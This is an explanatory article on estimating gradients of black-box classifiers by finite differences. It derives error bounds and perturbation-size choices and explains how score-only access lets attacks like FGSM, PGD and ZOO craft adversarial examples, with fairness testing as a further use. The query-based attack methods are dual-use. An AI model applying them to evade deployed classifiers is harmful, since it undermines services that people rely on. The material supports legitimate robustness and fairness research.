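# Estimating gradients of black-box models by finite differences, and how estimation error affects gradient-guided search

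## Black-box models, gradients and finite differences

Finite-difference gradient estimation estimates how strongly each part of a model's input affects its output. A program changes one part of the input slightly and divides the resulting change in output by the size of the change in input. Repeating this for every part gives an estimate of the gradient, which many search methods follow. The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on black-box models, whose weights and internal computations the user cannot see. Attackers and testers use it to look for inputs that such models misclassify, and fairness testers use it to look for inputs on which the decision depends on an attribute such as age or gender.

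### What a classifier returns

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its input is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. A form with ten fields has d = 10, and an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel has d = 268,203. The classifier's full output is a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability.

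A user with score access sees the class probabilities, while a user with label access sees only the chosen class. Some services fall in between and return scores for only their top few classes. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) write that attacks using scores typically succeed more often and need fewer queries than attacks using labels alone.

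A query is one input for which a user gets the model's output. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) treats the number of queries as a main measure of an attack's efficiency, since each query takes time and may cost money. A batch of n inputs counts as n queries, even if the model processes them together.

A white-box method does not need this accounting because it computes the true gradient from the model's internals, usually by backpropagation. This algorithm works backwards through a network's layers and requires its weights.

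### The gradient and its estimate

Take a bank's model with two inputs, an applicant's income x₁ and existing debt x₂, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model returns a probability f(x₁, x₂) for the class "approve" and 1 − f for "refuse". Suppose an applicant at x = (0.5, 0.4) gets f = 0.51. Suppose also that a tiny rise in income raises f by 0.3 times the rise, and a tiny rise in debt lowers f by 0.4 times the rise. These two rates are the partial derivatives of f, and the gradient is the list of them:

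∇f(x) = (0.3, −0.4)

For any small move v = (v₁, v₂), f changes by about 0.3v₁ − 0.4v₂, the inner product of the gradient and the move. So we can use the gradient to estimate the effect of any small move, including one that changes both inputs. Among small moves of equal length, the one in the direction of the gradient, here (0.6, −0.8), raises f the most. f increases at a rate of 0.5 in that direction, which equals the length of the gradient. A small move along (0.8, 0.6), perpendicular to the gradient, leaves f almost unchanged.

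A program without access to the weights can approximate each partial derivative by a finite difference. For a function of one input there are two common versions:

Forward difference: (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h

Central difference: (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h)

Here h is the perturbation size, the distance the program moves the input to take the measurement. The exact derivative is the limit of the forward difference as h approaches zero.

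*MAFT*, a fairness-testing paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), illustrates the forward difference with f(x) = x² at x = 2, where the true derivative is 4. With a step of h = 0.001, f(2.001) is 4.004001, so the forward difference is 0.004001 / 0.001 = 4.001. The central difference uses f(2.001) and f(1.999), which is 3.996001, and gives 0.008 / 0.002 = 4.

For x², the forward difference equals 2x + h, so its error is exactly h. In the central difference, the errors on the two sides cancel, leaving 2x. They cancel completely only for functions with no terms beyond the square. For x³ at x = 2, where the true derivative is 12, the forward difference with h = 0.001 gives 12.006001 and the central difference gives 12.000001. This error, called truncation error, comes from the function's curvature over the distance h. A smaller h reduces it, but dividing by a very small h magnifies any rounding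 or noise in the outputs, so the choice of h is a compromise.

With d inputs, the program perturbs one at a time. Write uᵢ for the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The estimate ĝ of the gradient then has the components

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x)) / h, for i = 1, …, d

For x₁² + x₂² at (2, 3), where the true gradient is (4, 6), Wang and colleagues obtain (4.001, 6.001) with h = 0.001. Estimating the gradient at one point takes d + 1 queries with forward differences, because all the components share one query of f(x), and 2d with central differences. That is 3 and 4 queries, respectively, for the bank's model, and 268,204 and 536,406 for an image classifier with 268,203 inputs. Backpropagation computes all d components with about as much computation as running the model once or a few times.

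The perturbation can change several inputs at once. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) gives both formulas for an arbitrary direction u, with f(x + h·u) in place of f(x + h). The result estimates the slope of f in that direction. Random-direction estimators average k such estimates, and k can be much smaller than d.

These formulas cannot be used directly with label access. If the bank reports only "approve" or "refuse", changing income by 0.001 will nearly always leave the answer unchanged, so the finite difference is zero. Methods for label access therefore have to measure something else, such as how far the input must move before the label changes.

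Finite-difference formulas come from numerical analysis. Optimisation researchers used them for problems where they could compute a function's values but not its derivatives, and Larson and colleagues note that many of the earliest derivative-free methods relied on them. In *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trace this kind of gradient estimation to work in the 1950s and 1980s. Researchers began using it to attack neural networks in 2017.

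### Adversarial examples and gradient-guided search

An adversarial example is an input x′ that someone has made by changing an original input x, within a set limit R, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. A common rule is that no component may change by more than R. Another is that the Euclidean length of x′ − x may not exceed R. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites, among other known cases, altered images of stop signs that a model classified as speed limit signs.

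The changes can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet classified a photograph by shifting each input value by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Their explanation also shows why a gradient helps a search. Suppose the output is roughly linear in its d inputs, with slopes of average size m. If every input moves by R in the direction that increases the output, the effects add up to R·m·d, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves further. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel. With 10,000 inputs and slopes of equal size, the right directions change the output by 10,000·R·m, while random ones typically change it by around 100·R·m. A search can get the larger change in one step by using the signs of the gradient.

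Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses a loss J(x, y), a number that rises as the model's output for x moves away from the correct label y. A usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability of y. The method moves every input by the full permitted amount, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + R · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the component is zero). Suppose "approve" is the correct answer for the bank's applicant. Raising the loss then means lowering f, so the signs are −1 for income and +1 for debt. With R = 0.02, the changed input is (0.48, 0.42), and f falls by about 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.014, from 0.51 to 0.496. The label becomes "refuse", so the changed input is an adversarial example.

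Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1, with a limit of 0.25. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a neural network misclassified 89.4%.

FGSM relies on the slope at the starting point, which may be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in this form:

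xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Here t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which returns the input to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted region. If the limit applies to each component, projection cuts any change larger than R back to R. The distance h is used to measure the slope, α to move the input, and R to limit the total change.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other search using only gradients would do significantly better. Their experiments covered particular networks and do not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

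Both methods use the model's internals in one place only, the term ∇J. Score access is enough to replace it. The attacker knows the label y, can compute the loss from the returned probabilities, and can therefore take finite differences of J instead of f. Calling the resulting estimate ĝ, the two methods become:

x′ = x + R · sign(ĝ(x))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(ĝ(xₜ)))

Some attacks use a different loss. Javeri and colleagues, for instance, minimize the gap between the two highest probabilities, which reverses the sign of the step but changes nothing else.

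*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) credits *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) with the first attack to use finite differences in this way. The substitution is simple but requires many queries. Ten steps of PGD with a full forward-difference estimate at each would take about 2.7 million queries on a classifier with 268,203 inputs.

### Individual discriminatory instances

Fairness testers look for a different kind of input. Some attributes, such as age, race or gender, are protected, meaning that the decision should not depend on them. Wang and colleagues call an input x an individual discriminatory instance if there is another input x′ that matches x on every non-protected attribute, differs on at least one protected attribute, and receives a different label. Their example has ten attributes, of which the second is gender:

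x = [0, 1, 30, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0]

x′ = [0, 0, 30, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0]

If the model approves one of these people and refuses the other, both inputs are discriminatory instances.

The definition differs from that of an adversarial example in two ways. Nobody needs to know the correct decision, since the disagreement between the two labels is itself the fault. The change also doesn't necessarily have to be small. In an example from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), a small network gives different outputs for the inputs [0, 5] and [6, 5], whose protected values differ by 6.

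A gradient is useful here because most applicants' scores are not close to the approval threshold. Suppose that the bank approves applicants who score above 0.5, and that switching gender lowers f by 0.02 for every applicant in one group. Only applicants in that group who score between 0.5 and 0.52 lose their approval after the switch. A search can start from an ordinary applicant and follow the gradient over the non-protected attributes until it reaches that range.

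### Three measures of a good estimate

How good an estimate has to be depends on how the search uses it. Write g for the true gradient and ĝ for the estimate. Researchers use three measures:

- The length of the error vector, ‖ĝ − g‖. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, ask that this length be at most a fraction θ of the length of g, with θ below 1.
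- Cosine similarity, the inner product of ĝ and g divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses it to judge estimates made from labels alone. Ilyas and colleagues use a close relative, the inner product of g with an estimate of length 1.
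- The share of correct signs, meaning the fraction of components in which ĝ and g agree on whether the output rises or falls.

The measures can disagree sharply, even with two inputs:

| True gradient g | Estimate ĝ | Length of error vector | Cosine similarity | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4) | (3, −4) | 4.5 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| (1, 0.01) | (1, −0.01) | 0.02 | 0.9998 | 1 of 2 |
| (1, 0.01) | (0.01, 1) | 1.40 | 0.02 | 2 of 2 |

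In the first row, the estimate is ten times too long. Its error vector is nine times as long as the gradient, so the estimate is very poor by the first measure, but it is perfect by the other two. The extra length does not affect FGSM, because the sign function discards length. It also does not affect the usual form of PGD under a Euclidean limit, which divides the estimate by its own length before taking a step. However, a search that moved by a fixed multiple of ĝ would go ten times too far.

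The other two rows show that an estimate can be accurate in direction but not in signs, or the reverse. In the second row, one of the two signs is wrong, but it belongs to an input that has little effect on the function, so an FGSM step of size R still raises the function by about 0.99R instead of 1.01R. In the third row, both signs are right and FGSM loses nothing, but a Euclidean step of length R gains only about 0.02R out of a possible R.

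A small error vector guarantees that the estimate points in roughly the same direction as g. If the error is at most θ times as long as g, the cosine similarity between the estimate and g is at least √(1 − θ²), or 0.87 for θ = 0.5. The signs of the components may still be wrong, since a very small error can change the sign of a component of g that is close to zero.

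## How the size of the perturbation determines the error

The best perturbation size h balances truncation error against errors in the model's outputs. It can be very small when the outputs are precise, but is much larger when the model rounds its scores to a few decimals. With such rounding, even the best h gives a poor gradient estimate.

### Truncation error

Taylor's theorem describes a smooth function near x by means of its derivatives at x. For a function of one input,

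f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′(x) + (h²/2)·f″(x) + (h³/6)·f‴(x) + …

Subtracting f(x) and dividing by h turns the left side into the forward difference:

(f(x + h) − f(x)) / h = f′(x) + (h/2)·f″(x) + (h²/6)·f‴(x) + …

Everything after f′(x) is truncation error. When h is small, nearly all of it comes from the term (h/2)·f″(x), so halving h roughly halves the error.

For the central difference, we also need the expansion of f(x − h), in which the terms with odd powers of h change sign. Subtracting it from the first expansion removes both f(x) and the h² term, which leaves

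(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / (2h) = f′(x) + (h²/6)·f‴(x) + …

With central differences, halving h cuts the error to about a quarter. The earlier example of x³ at x = 2 fits both formulas. At that point f″ = 12 and f‴ = 6, so with h = 0.001 the forward error should be 0.006 + 0.000001 and the central error 0.000001. The true derivative is 12, and the two estimates were 12.006001 and 12.000001.

Error bounds use constants that hold everywhere, because the function may curve more sharply a short distance from x than at x itself. L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, so the gradient changes between any two points by at most L times the distance between them. M is the corresponding constant for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The truncation error in one component is at most L·h/2 for forward differences and M·h²/6 for central differences.

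### Output error

Rounding, randomness inside the model, or noise that the provider adds as a defence may shift each output from the exact f(x) by up to e in either direction. In the worst case, the two outputs err in opposite directions, so their difference is wrong by 2e. Dividing by the distance between the two points gives an error of up to 2e/h for the forward difference and 2e/(2h) = e/h for the central difference.

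Adding the two kinds of error gives a bound for one component. If each of d components is wrong by at most some amount a, the error vector has a length of at most √d·a. Berahas and colleagues state the resulting bounds for the whole gradient:

Forward: ‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ √d·L·h/2 + 2√d·e/h

Central: ‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ √d·M·h²/6 + √d·e/h

These bounds hold for any output error no larger than e, even one that an opponent chooses. Ordinary rounding rarely produces the worst case in every component at once, so actual errors are usually smaller than the bounds.

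### The best perturbation size

The forward bound is smallest where its derivative with respect to h is zero, which means L/2 = 2e/h². Solving for h gives

h = 2√(e/L)

At this value, truncation and output error each contribute √(e·L) per component, for a total of 2√(e·L). The length of the error vector is at most 2√(d·e·L). Because of the square root, outputs that are 100 times more accurate make the estimate only 10 times more accurate.

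For central differences, the same calculation gives M·h/3 = e/h², so the best value is h = ∛(3e/M). Berahas and colleagues derive this value in their text, but their summary table lists ∛(6e/M), which is where the two error terms are equal. For forward differences, the h that makes the terms equal also minimizes their sum, but the truncation error of central differences grows faster with h, so the sum is smallest where truncation error is half the output error. At this minimum, the bound per component is about 1.04·∛(M·e²). The value in the table raises the bound by only about 6%, which matters little in practice.

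Forward differences also need only an approximate h. If h is c times the best value, the forward error bound is (c + 1/c)/2 times its minimum. An h that is off by a factor of 2 raises the bound by 25%, and one that is off by a factor of 10 makes it about five times as large.

### Two examples of rounding

The next table applies these formulas to two models with L = M = 1. One returns 32-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, and the other rounds its scores to three decimals.

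| Output | e | Best h, forward | Error per component, forward | Best h, central | Error per component, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 0.00000006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.00002 |
| Three decimals | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

Suppose the bank's model from the previous section rounds its output to three decimals. The applicant's exact probability of approval is 0.51, and its slope with respect to income is 0.3. With h = 0.001, the exact probability rises from 0.5100 to 0.5103. Both round to 0.510, so the estimated slope is 0. If the probability had started at 0.5104, the outputs would have been 0.510 and 0.511, and the estimate would have been 1. No estimate between 0 and 1 is possible with this h, because the output moves in steps of 0.001. With h = 0.045, the exact probability rises by about 0.0135, and the rounded output rises by 0.013 or 0.014.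 The estimate is then 0.29 or 0.31, ignoring curvature.

The relative error is larger for inputs that affect the output less. An input with a slope of 0.01 changes the probability by only 0.00045 over the same distance. The rounded output therefore either stays the same or moves by 0.001, and the estimated slope is 0 or 0.022. Curvature can add or subtract another 0.022, so even the sign is unreliable. In the worst case, the error in the forward estimate is larger than any partial derivative below 0.045.

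Whether the remaining information is enough depends on the length of the gradient. With forward differences, the bound of Berahas and colleagues can guarantee an error vector of at most θ times that length only if

‖g‖ ≥ 2√(d·L·e)/θ

For the bank's model with θ = 0.5, the gradient's length must be at least 0.0014 with 32-bit outputs and 0.13 with three-decimal outputs. Its actual length is 0.5, which is enough in both cases, and h does not need fine tuning. Any h between about 0.0000007 and 0.35 meets the requirement with 32-bit outputs, as does any h between about 0.006 and 0.35 with three-decimal outputs.

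The requirement is much harder to meet when the model has many inputs. For an image classifier with 268,203 inputs and the same L, the gradient's length must be at least 0.5 with 32-bit outputs and at least 46 with outputs given to three decimals. Below these lengths, no choice of h guarantees the accuracy, and Berahas and colleagues warn that an optimizer relying on the estimates may stop making progress.

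The value e = 0.00000006 covers only the rounding of the final output, but a network also rounds at every layer, so its true output error may be larger. A model that returns 16-bit numbers is close to the three-decimal case, since rounding a number near 1 to 16 bits can shift it by up to about 0.0005. If an image service accepts only 8-bit files and pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, h cannot be smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004.

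### Kinks in ReLU networks

The bounds assume that the gradient changes gradually, but many neural networks violate this assumption. A common component is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A network of linear layers and ReLUs divides the input space into many regions, and its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, are linear within each region. The slope can jump at the border between two regions, and if it does, no finite L exists.

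Inside one region, a finite difference of a logit has no truncation error, however large h is. Across a kink the estimate can be badly wrong. Take max(0, x) at x = −0.01, where the true slope is 0. With h = 0.1, the forward difference compares the values at −0.01 and 0.09:

(0.09 − 0) / 0.1 = 0.9

A central difference gives 0.45, still far from the true slope of 0. Reducing h helps only once h approaches the distance to the kink. The forward estimate is 0.5 with h = 0.02, 0.09 with h = 0.011, and exactly 0 with h = 0.01 or less. In general, if the slope jumps by J at a distance s from x, a forward difference with h > s has an error of J·(1 − s/h).

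This error does not always harm a search. The estimate of 0.9 is the average slope over the next 0.1 units, which is useful if the search is about to move that far. It is still a poor estimate of the gradient at x, and would show up as an error in a comparison with backpropagation.

### Saturated probabilities

A second problem arises when the model is very confident. A two-class classifier often converts its logit z into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At z = 12 the probability is 0.999994, and the slope is only about 0.000006. Raising the logit by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.00000006, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1, or one unit of rounding.

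The program can then barely rank the inputs by how much they matter. A perturbation with half the effect on the logit would change the output by zero or one unit, and a perturbation with a slightly larger effect would change it by one or two. Above a logit of about 17.3, the 32-bit output is exactly 1, and small perturbations don't change it. If scores are rounded to three decimals, the output reaches 1.000 at a logit of about 7.6.

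Taking logarithms solves the problem for the unlikely class. Its probability in the example is 0.000006, which a floating-point number still stores to about seven significant digits. When the logit rises by 0.01, this probability falls by about 1% and its logarithm by 0.01, which is easy to measure.

Taking the logarithm of the likely class's probability does not help in the same way, because the slope is still about 0.000006. This affects untargeted attacks that use the loss from the previous section, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, because that loss is nearly flat as long as the model is confident and correct.

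Attackers can avoid this by using a margin, the difference between two log-probabilities. For several classes, a model usually computes probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The sum in the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels:

log pₐ − log p_b = zₐ − z_b

The attacker thus recovers a difference of logits from the probabilities alone. In the two-class example, the margin is 12, and it changes by 0.01 when the logit changes by 0.01. In a ReLU network, the margin is also linear within each region, so it has none of the curvature that softmax adds to the probabilities.

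In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) used this margin for targeted attacks on image classifiers. They subtracted the loss for the target class from the loss for the original class, which leaves the target's logit minus the original's. When they did not know the correct class, they instead used the highest-scoring class other than the target.

Taking logarithms does not recover digits that the service has rounded away. An error of e in a small probability p becomes an error of about e/p in its logarithm. Rounding to three decimals causes an error of up to 0.0005, which becomes an error of up to about 0.0025 in the logarithm at p = 0.2 and 0.05 at p = 0.01. A probability of 0.000006 is rounded to 0.000, which has no logarithm. The margin is therefore most useful when the service returns probabilities at full floating-point precision.

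### Choosing h when L and e are unknown

Numerical software commonly sets h by default to the square root of machine precision, multiplied by |x| if |x| is greater than 1 (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021, *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*). Machine precision is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the computer can represent. The rule gives h ≈ 0.00035 for 32-bit numbers and h ≈ 0.000000015 for 64-bit ones. The first value suits the 32-bit example above, but using the second there would be a serious mistake because the output error could reach 8 per component. Shi and colleagues call the rule a poor choice when output errors are large.

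A better choice requires an estimate of e. If a service rounds its scores, the number of decimals gives e directly. If its outputs vary at random, a user can send the same input several times and measure the spread. Rounding inside the model is harder to detect because repeated queries return the same value, but a difference table can help. The program queries equally spaced points, subtracts neighbouring outputs, then repeatedly subtracts neighbouring differences. The smooth part of the function soon nearly vanishes, and the remaining variation comes from output error.

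L is harder to find. Older methods first estimate the second derivative and then use it in the formula for h, but that estimate also requires choosing a perturbation size. Shi and colleagues describe one such method, by Moré and Wild, which tries at most two sizes and then either accepts an estimate or reports failure. One of its tests compares the change in f with the size of f, so adding a large constant to f can make the test succeed even though it does not change the slope.

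Shi and colleagues instead search for h directly. For a trial value of h, their method computes the ratio

r = |f(x + 4h) − 4f(x + h) + 3f(x)| / (8e)

The value and slope of f at x cancel in the numerator, leaving about 6h²·f″(x) plus output errors that add up to at most 8e. The ratio is therefore about 0.75·h²·|f″(x)|/e, give or take 1, and at the best h it would be about 3. A low ratio means noise dominates and h is too small, while a high one means curvature dominates and h is too large. The method accepts any h with a ratio between 1.5 and 6. Otherwise it multiplies or divides h by 4 until it has one value that is too small and one that is too large, then repeatedly tries the midpoint.

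Suppose that f″ = 1 and e = 0.0005, as in the three-decimal example, and ignore the noise in the ratio itself. The search goes as follows:

| Trial h | Ratio r | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 1.0 | too small, multiply by 4 |
| 0.103 | 16 | too large, try the midpoint |
| 0.065 | 6.25 | slightly too large, try the midpoint |
| 0.045 | 3.1 | accept |

The result is almost exactly the best value of 0.045. The search takes eight queries, and the last ones include f(x + h), so the forward difference needs no more queries. More generally, when higher derivatives are negligible, the limits of 1.5 and 6 keep h between about 0.4 and 1.5 times the best value, so the error bound is at most 43% above its minimum.

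Shi and colleagues tested the method on the cosine function with noise levels from 0.00000001 to 0.1, and the h it found was close to the best at every level. They then tried four difficult functions with e = 0.001 and six different difference formulas, again with near-optimal results. One of the functions is almost flat at the chosen point but rises steeply further away, like a saturated probability, so a formula that uses only the curvature at that point can select a step that is far too large.

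The method still needs a reasonable value of e. It tends to return too large an h if the user overestimates e, and it may return too small an h or never finish if the user underestimates e. Starting with too large an h can also cause big errors, although Shi and colleagues saw this only rarely. If the function is linear, the ratio never reaches 1.5, so h keeps growing until the method hits its limit on trials. This is harmless, since a larger h only reduces the effect of noise. For a logit in a ReLU network, h instead grows until the test point at x + 4h crosses a kink, usually while x + h is still on the near side.

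Running this search for each of 268,203 inputs, at eight queries each, would take around two million queries. Running it along a few directions and using the same h for the rest would take fewer. Shi and colleagues suggest that an optimizer start each new search from the previous h.

Another approach, which Shi and colleagues attribute to Stepleman and Winarsky, requires neither L nor e. The program computes central differences with smaller and smaller h and measures how much each estimate differs from the last. These differences shrink while truncation error dominates and begin to grow once output error dominates, so the program keeps the smallest h tried before they start growing.

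Many users try several values of h and keep the one that works best for their task. Willmott and colleagues chose their attack settings by grid search, and one fairness-testing experiment tried values of h from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. These users judge h by how well the search performs, so the value they choose may not necessarily give the most accurate gradient.

### When each query has its own noise

When the outputs contain random noise, the error depends on whether the two queries in a finite difference share the same noise, which a fixed bound e does not capture. If a random event adds 0.01 to both outputs, the addition cancels in the subtraction, and h can be as small as rounding allows. If one output is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the subtraction leaves an error of 0.02, and dividing by a small h magnifies it.

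Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, study cases where the noise cannot be shared because it depends on the input. In one example, a shop sets its prices and then observes demand. Customers respond to the prices on display, so the shop cannot observe the same customers at two sets of prices under identical conditions. In another, a bank changes its lending model and applicants then adjust their details to suit the new rules.

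Their analysis assumes that the noise averages out to zero and has a standard deviation of at most σ. The program makes m observations at each point and averages them. For central differences, the expected squared length of the error vector is then at most

3σ²d/(2h²m) + 3L²dh²/4

The first term comes from noise and the second from truncation. Their sum is smallest at h = ⁴√(2σ²/(mL²)). With one observation per point, this is about 1.2·√(σ/L), so the best h is again proportional to √(σ/L).

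If the Hessian also changes gradually, the second term becomes M²dh⁴/12. Hikima and Takeda then use h = ⁶√(18σ²/(mM²)), which makes the two terms equal. Their sum is smallest with 9 in place of 18, so making the terms equal does not exactly minimize it, as with the central differences of Berahas and colleagues.

Averaging reduces this kind of error, but slowly. With σ = 0.01 and L = 1, the best h for a single observation per point is 0.12, and the bound gives a typical error of about 0.15 per component. With 16 observations per point, the best h falls to 0.06 and the error to 0.07, so halving the error takes 16 times as many queries. Averaging does not reduce rounding error if the program repeats the same query, because it gets the same rounded value each time.

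Hikima and Takeda also compared perturbation directions in simulations of pricing several products and of applicants responding to a classifier. Estimators that averaged over random directions performed better than those that changed one input at a time. The paper's theory suggests that this is because random directions allow a larger h, which reduces the effect of the noise. With random directions, one part of the truncation error no longer grows with d, and averaging over enough directions makes the other part small.

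Willmott and colleagues shared the noise between queries in their attack. They looked for a single change that would make a classifier err on most images, using only two queries per image. Some images have a much higher loss than others, which adds noise to an average over many images. They queried each image once with the perturbation added and once with it subtracted, so the image's own loss largely cancelled in the difference between the two results.

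With only one query per image, this cancellation is impossible. For that case, Willmott and colleagues used an evolutionary search that ranks candidate changes by their loss and takes no finite differences. After 500 MNIST images, the two-query method fooled the classifier on 88.7% of test images, compared with 15.1% for the one-query method. After 60,000 images, the figures were 90.3% and 83.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of shared noise, because the search methods differ and the two-query method used twice as many queries.

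### When more accurate outputs cost more

Some users can choose how accurate each output is, for instance by running a simulation for longer. *Wall-Clock Complexity for Zeroth-Order Optimization with Tunable Oracle Fidelity* (2026) analyses this choice by assuming that a query with error e takes time proportional to 1/e^γ, where γ describes how quickly the time grows as the error shrinks. For an estimate from random samples, γ = 2, since halving the error takes four times as many samples.

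With forward differences and h = 2√(e/L), the gradient error is proportional to √e. Halving the gradient error therefore requires outputs that are four times as accurate, and at γ = 2 each output takes 16 times as much computation. Hikima and Takeda's bound gives the same factor for averaging.

The extra work needed for accurate outputs can change which optimization method takes the least work overall. Accelerated gradient descent uses momentum from earlier steps to reach a minimum faster than plain gradient descent, but it also accumulates more of the gradient error. The analysis covers strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with at least some curvature in every direction. If κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature, the accelerated method needs about √κ times fewer steps, but its outputs must be √κ times more accurate. Each query then takes κ^(γ/2) times as much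 work, so the accelerated method takes less work overall only when γ is below 1.

Experiments with coordinate-wise forward differences broadly agreed with this prediction. Plain descent became more efficient at γ ≈ 0.9 in a regression problem with 81 features and at γ ≈ 0.6 in a digit classification problem. Both problems involved minimizing a convex function of a model's weights. A classifier's loss is generally not convex in its inputs, so the threshold may not carry over to a search for adversarial examples.

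In another experiment, the researchers adjusted eight weights in a small model for ranking web pages. They added random noise to the exact loss, with a standard deviation between 0.005 and 1, and charged for each query as if γ were 2. Each gradient estimate compared two points along a random direction, and the convergence test used a perturbation size of 0.1. The loss started about 0.22 above its minimum, and the goal was to bring it within 0.05 of the minimum.

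The runs that needed the least computation used very inaccurate outputs. With one gradient estimate per step, total computation fell as the noise increased and was lowest just below a standard deviation of 0.24, where the search stopped converging. This noise was about as large as the entire starting gap. With four estimates per step, the search still converged at 0.38. A search can converge despite so much noise because it takes many small steps, over which independent errors largely cancel. The result does not apply to rounding errors that push the estimate in the same direction at every step.

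The researchers also tried to measure γ for neural networks. While training two image classifiers, they computed the loss with both 16-bit and 64-bit numbers and treated the difference as the output error. They estimated γ to be 0.6 to 1 for a small network on MNIST and 0.7 to 1.6 for a larger one on CIFAR-10. These values are rough because the calculation combines an error with a single running time and its result depends on the unit of time. On MNIST, the error also fell as the loss fell, so a single value of e may not describe the model throughout a search.

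## Perturbing one input at a time or along random directions

Measuring every component of a d-dimensional gradient takes at least d + 1 queries, which is too many for most attacks on image classifiers. Measuring the slope along k random directions and combining the results takes far fewer queries, but the estimate is only weakly aligned with the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of about √(k/d).

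### One input at a time

The coordinate method perturbs one input at a time. Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, has d = 268,203 inputs, so estimating one gradient takes 268,204 queries with forward differences and 536,406 with central differences.

No query depends on the result of another, so the program can send them all at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries. Chen and colleagues say one query to Inception v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds each, the forward-difference queries would take an hour and a half if sent one after another. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions an image-moderation service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, a single gradient would cost about $640.

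### ZOO

In each iteration, the ZOO attack of Chen and colleagues picks 128 inputs, estimates their partial derivatives by central differences with h = 0.0001, and moves only those inputs. An iteration therefore takes 256 queries. ZOO minimizes the squared Euclidean length of the total change to the inputs plus a multiple of a margin between log-probabilities. It sets the size of each move with Adam, which keeps running averages of each input's past derivative estimates and of their squares.

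With one more query, at x itself, the same measurements also give the second derivative along each input:

(f(x + h·uᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·uᵢ)) / h²

Chen and colleagues tried using the estimated second derivative in Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to choose the step, but found Adam faster. Output error may be part of the reason. An error of e in each output can shift the second derivative by 4e/h². For the rounding error in 32-bit outputs near 1, with h = 0.0001, that is a shift of 24, compared with only 0.0006 for the first derivative.

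For ImageNet, ZOO also reduces the number of inputs it searches over. It searches for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, then enlarges this image to full size and adds it to the photograph. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,500 iterations per photograph, or 192,000 partial derivatives and 384,000 queries, which is fewer queries than one central-difference gradient over the full-size photograph would take. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs. A white-box attack of the same design succeeded on all of them with smaller changes, whose Euclidean length averaged 0.37, compared with 1.20 for ZOO.

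Targeted attacks took many more queries. In one deliberately hard case, Chen and colleagues tried to make the classifier label a photograph of a bagel as a grand piano. ZOO began with the 32 by 32 image, enlarged the search to 64 by 64, then 128 by 128, and concentrated on regions where it had already made large changes. It first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it did not succeed within the 20,000-iteration limit.

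### Averaging over random directions

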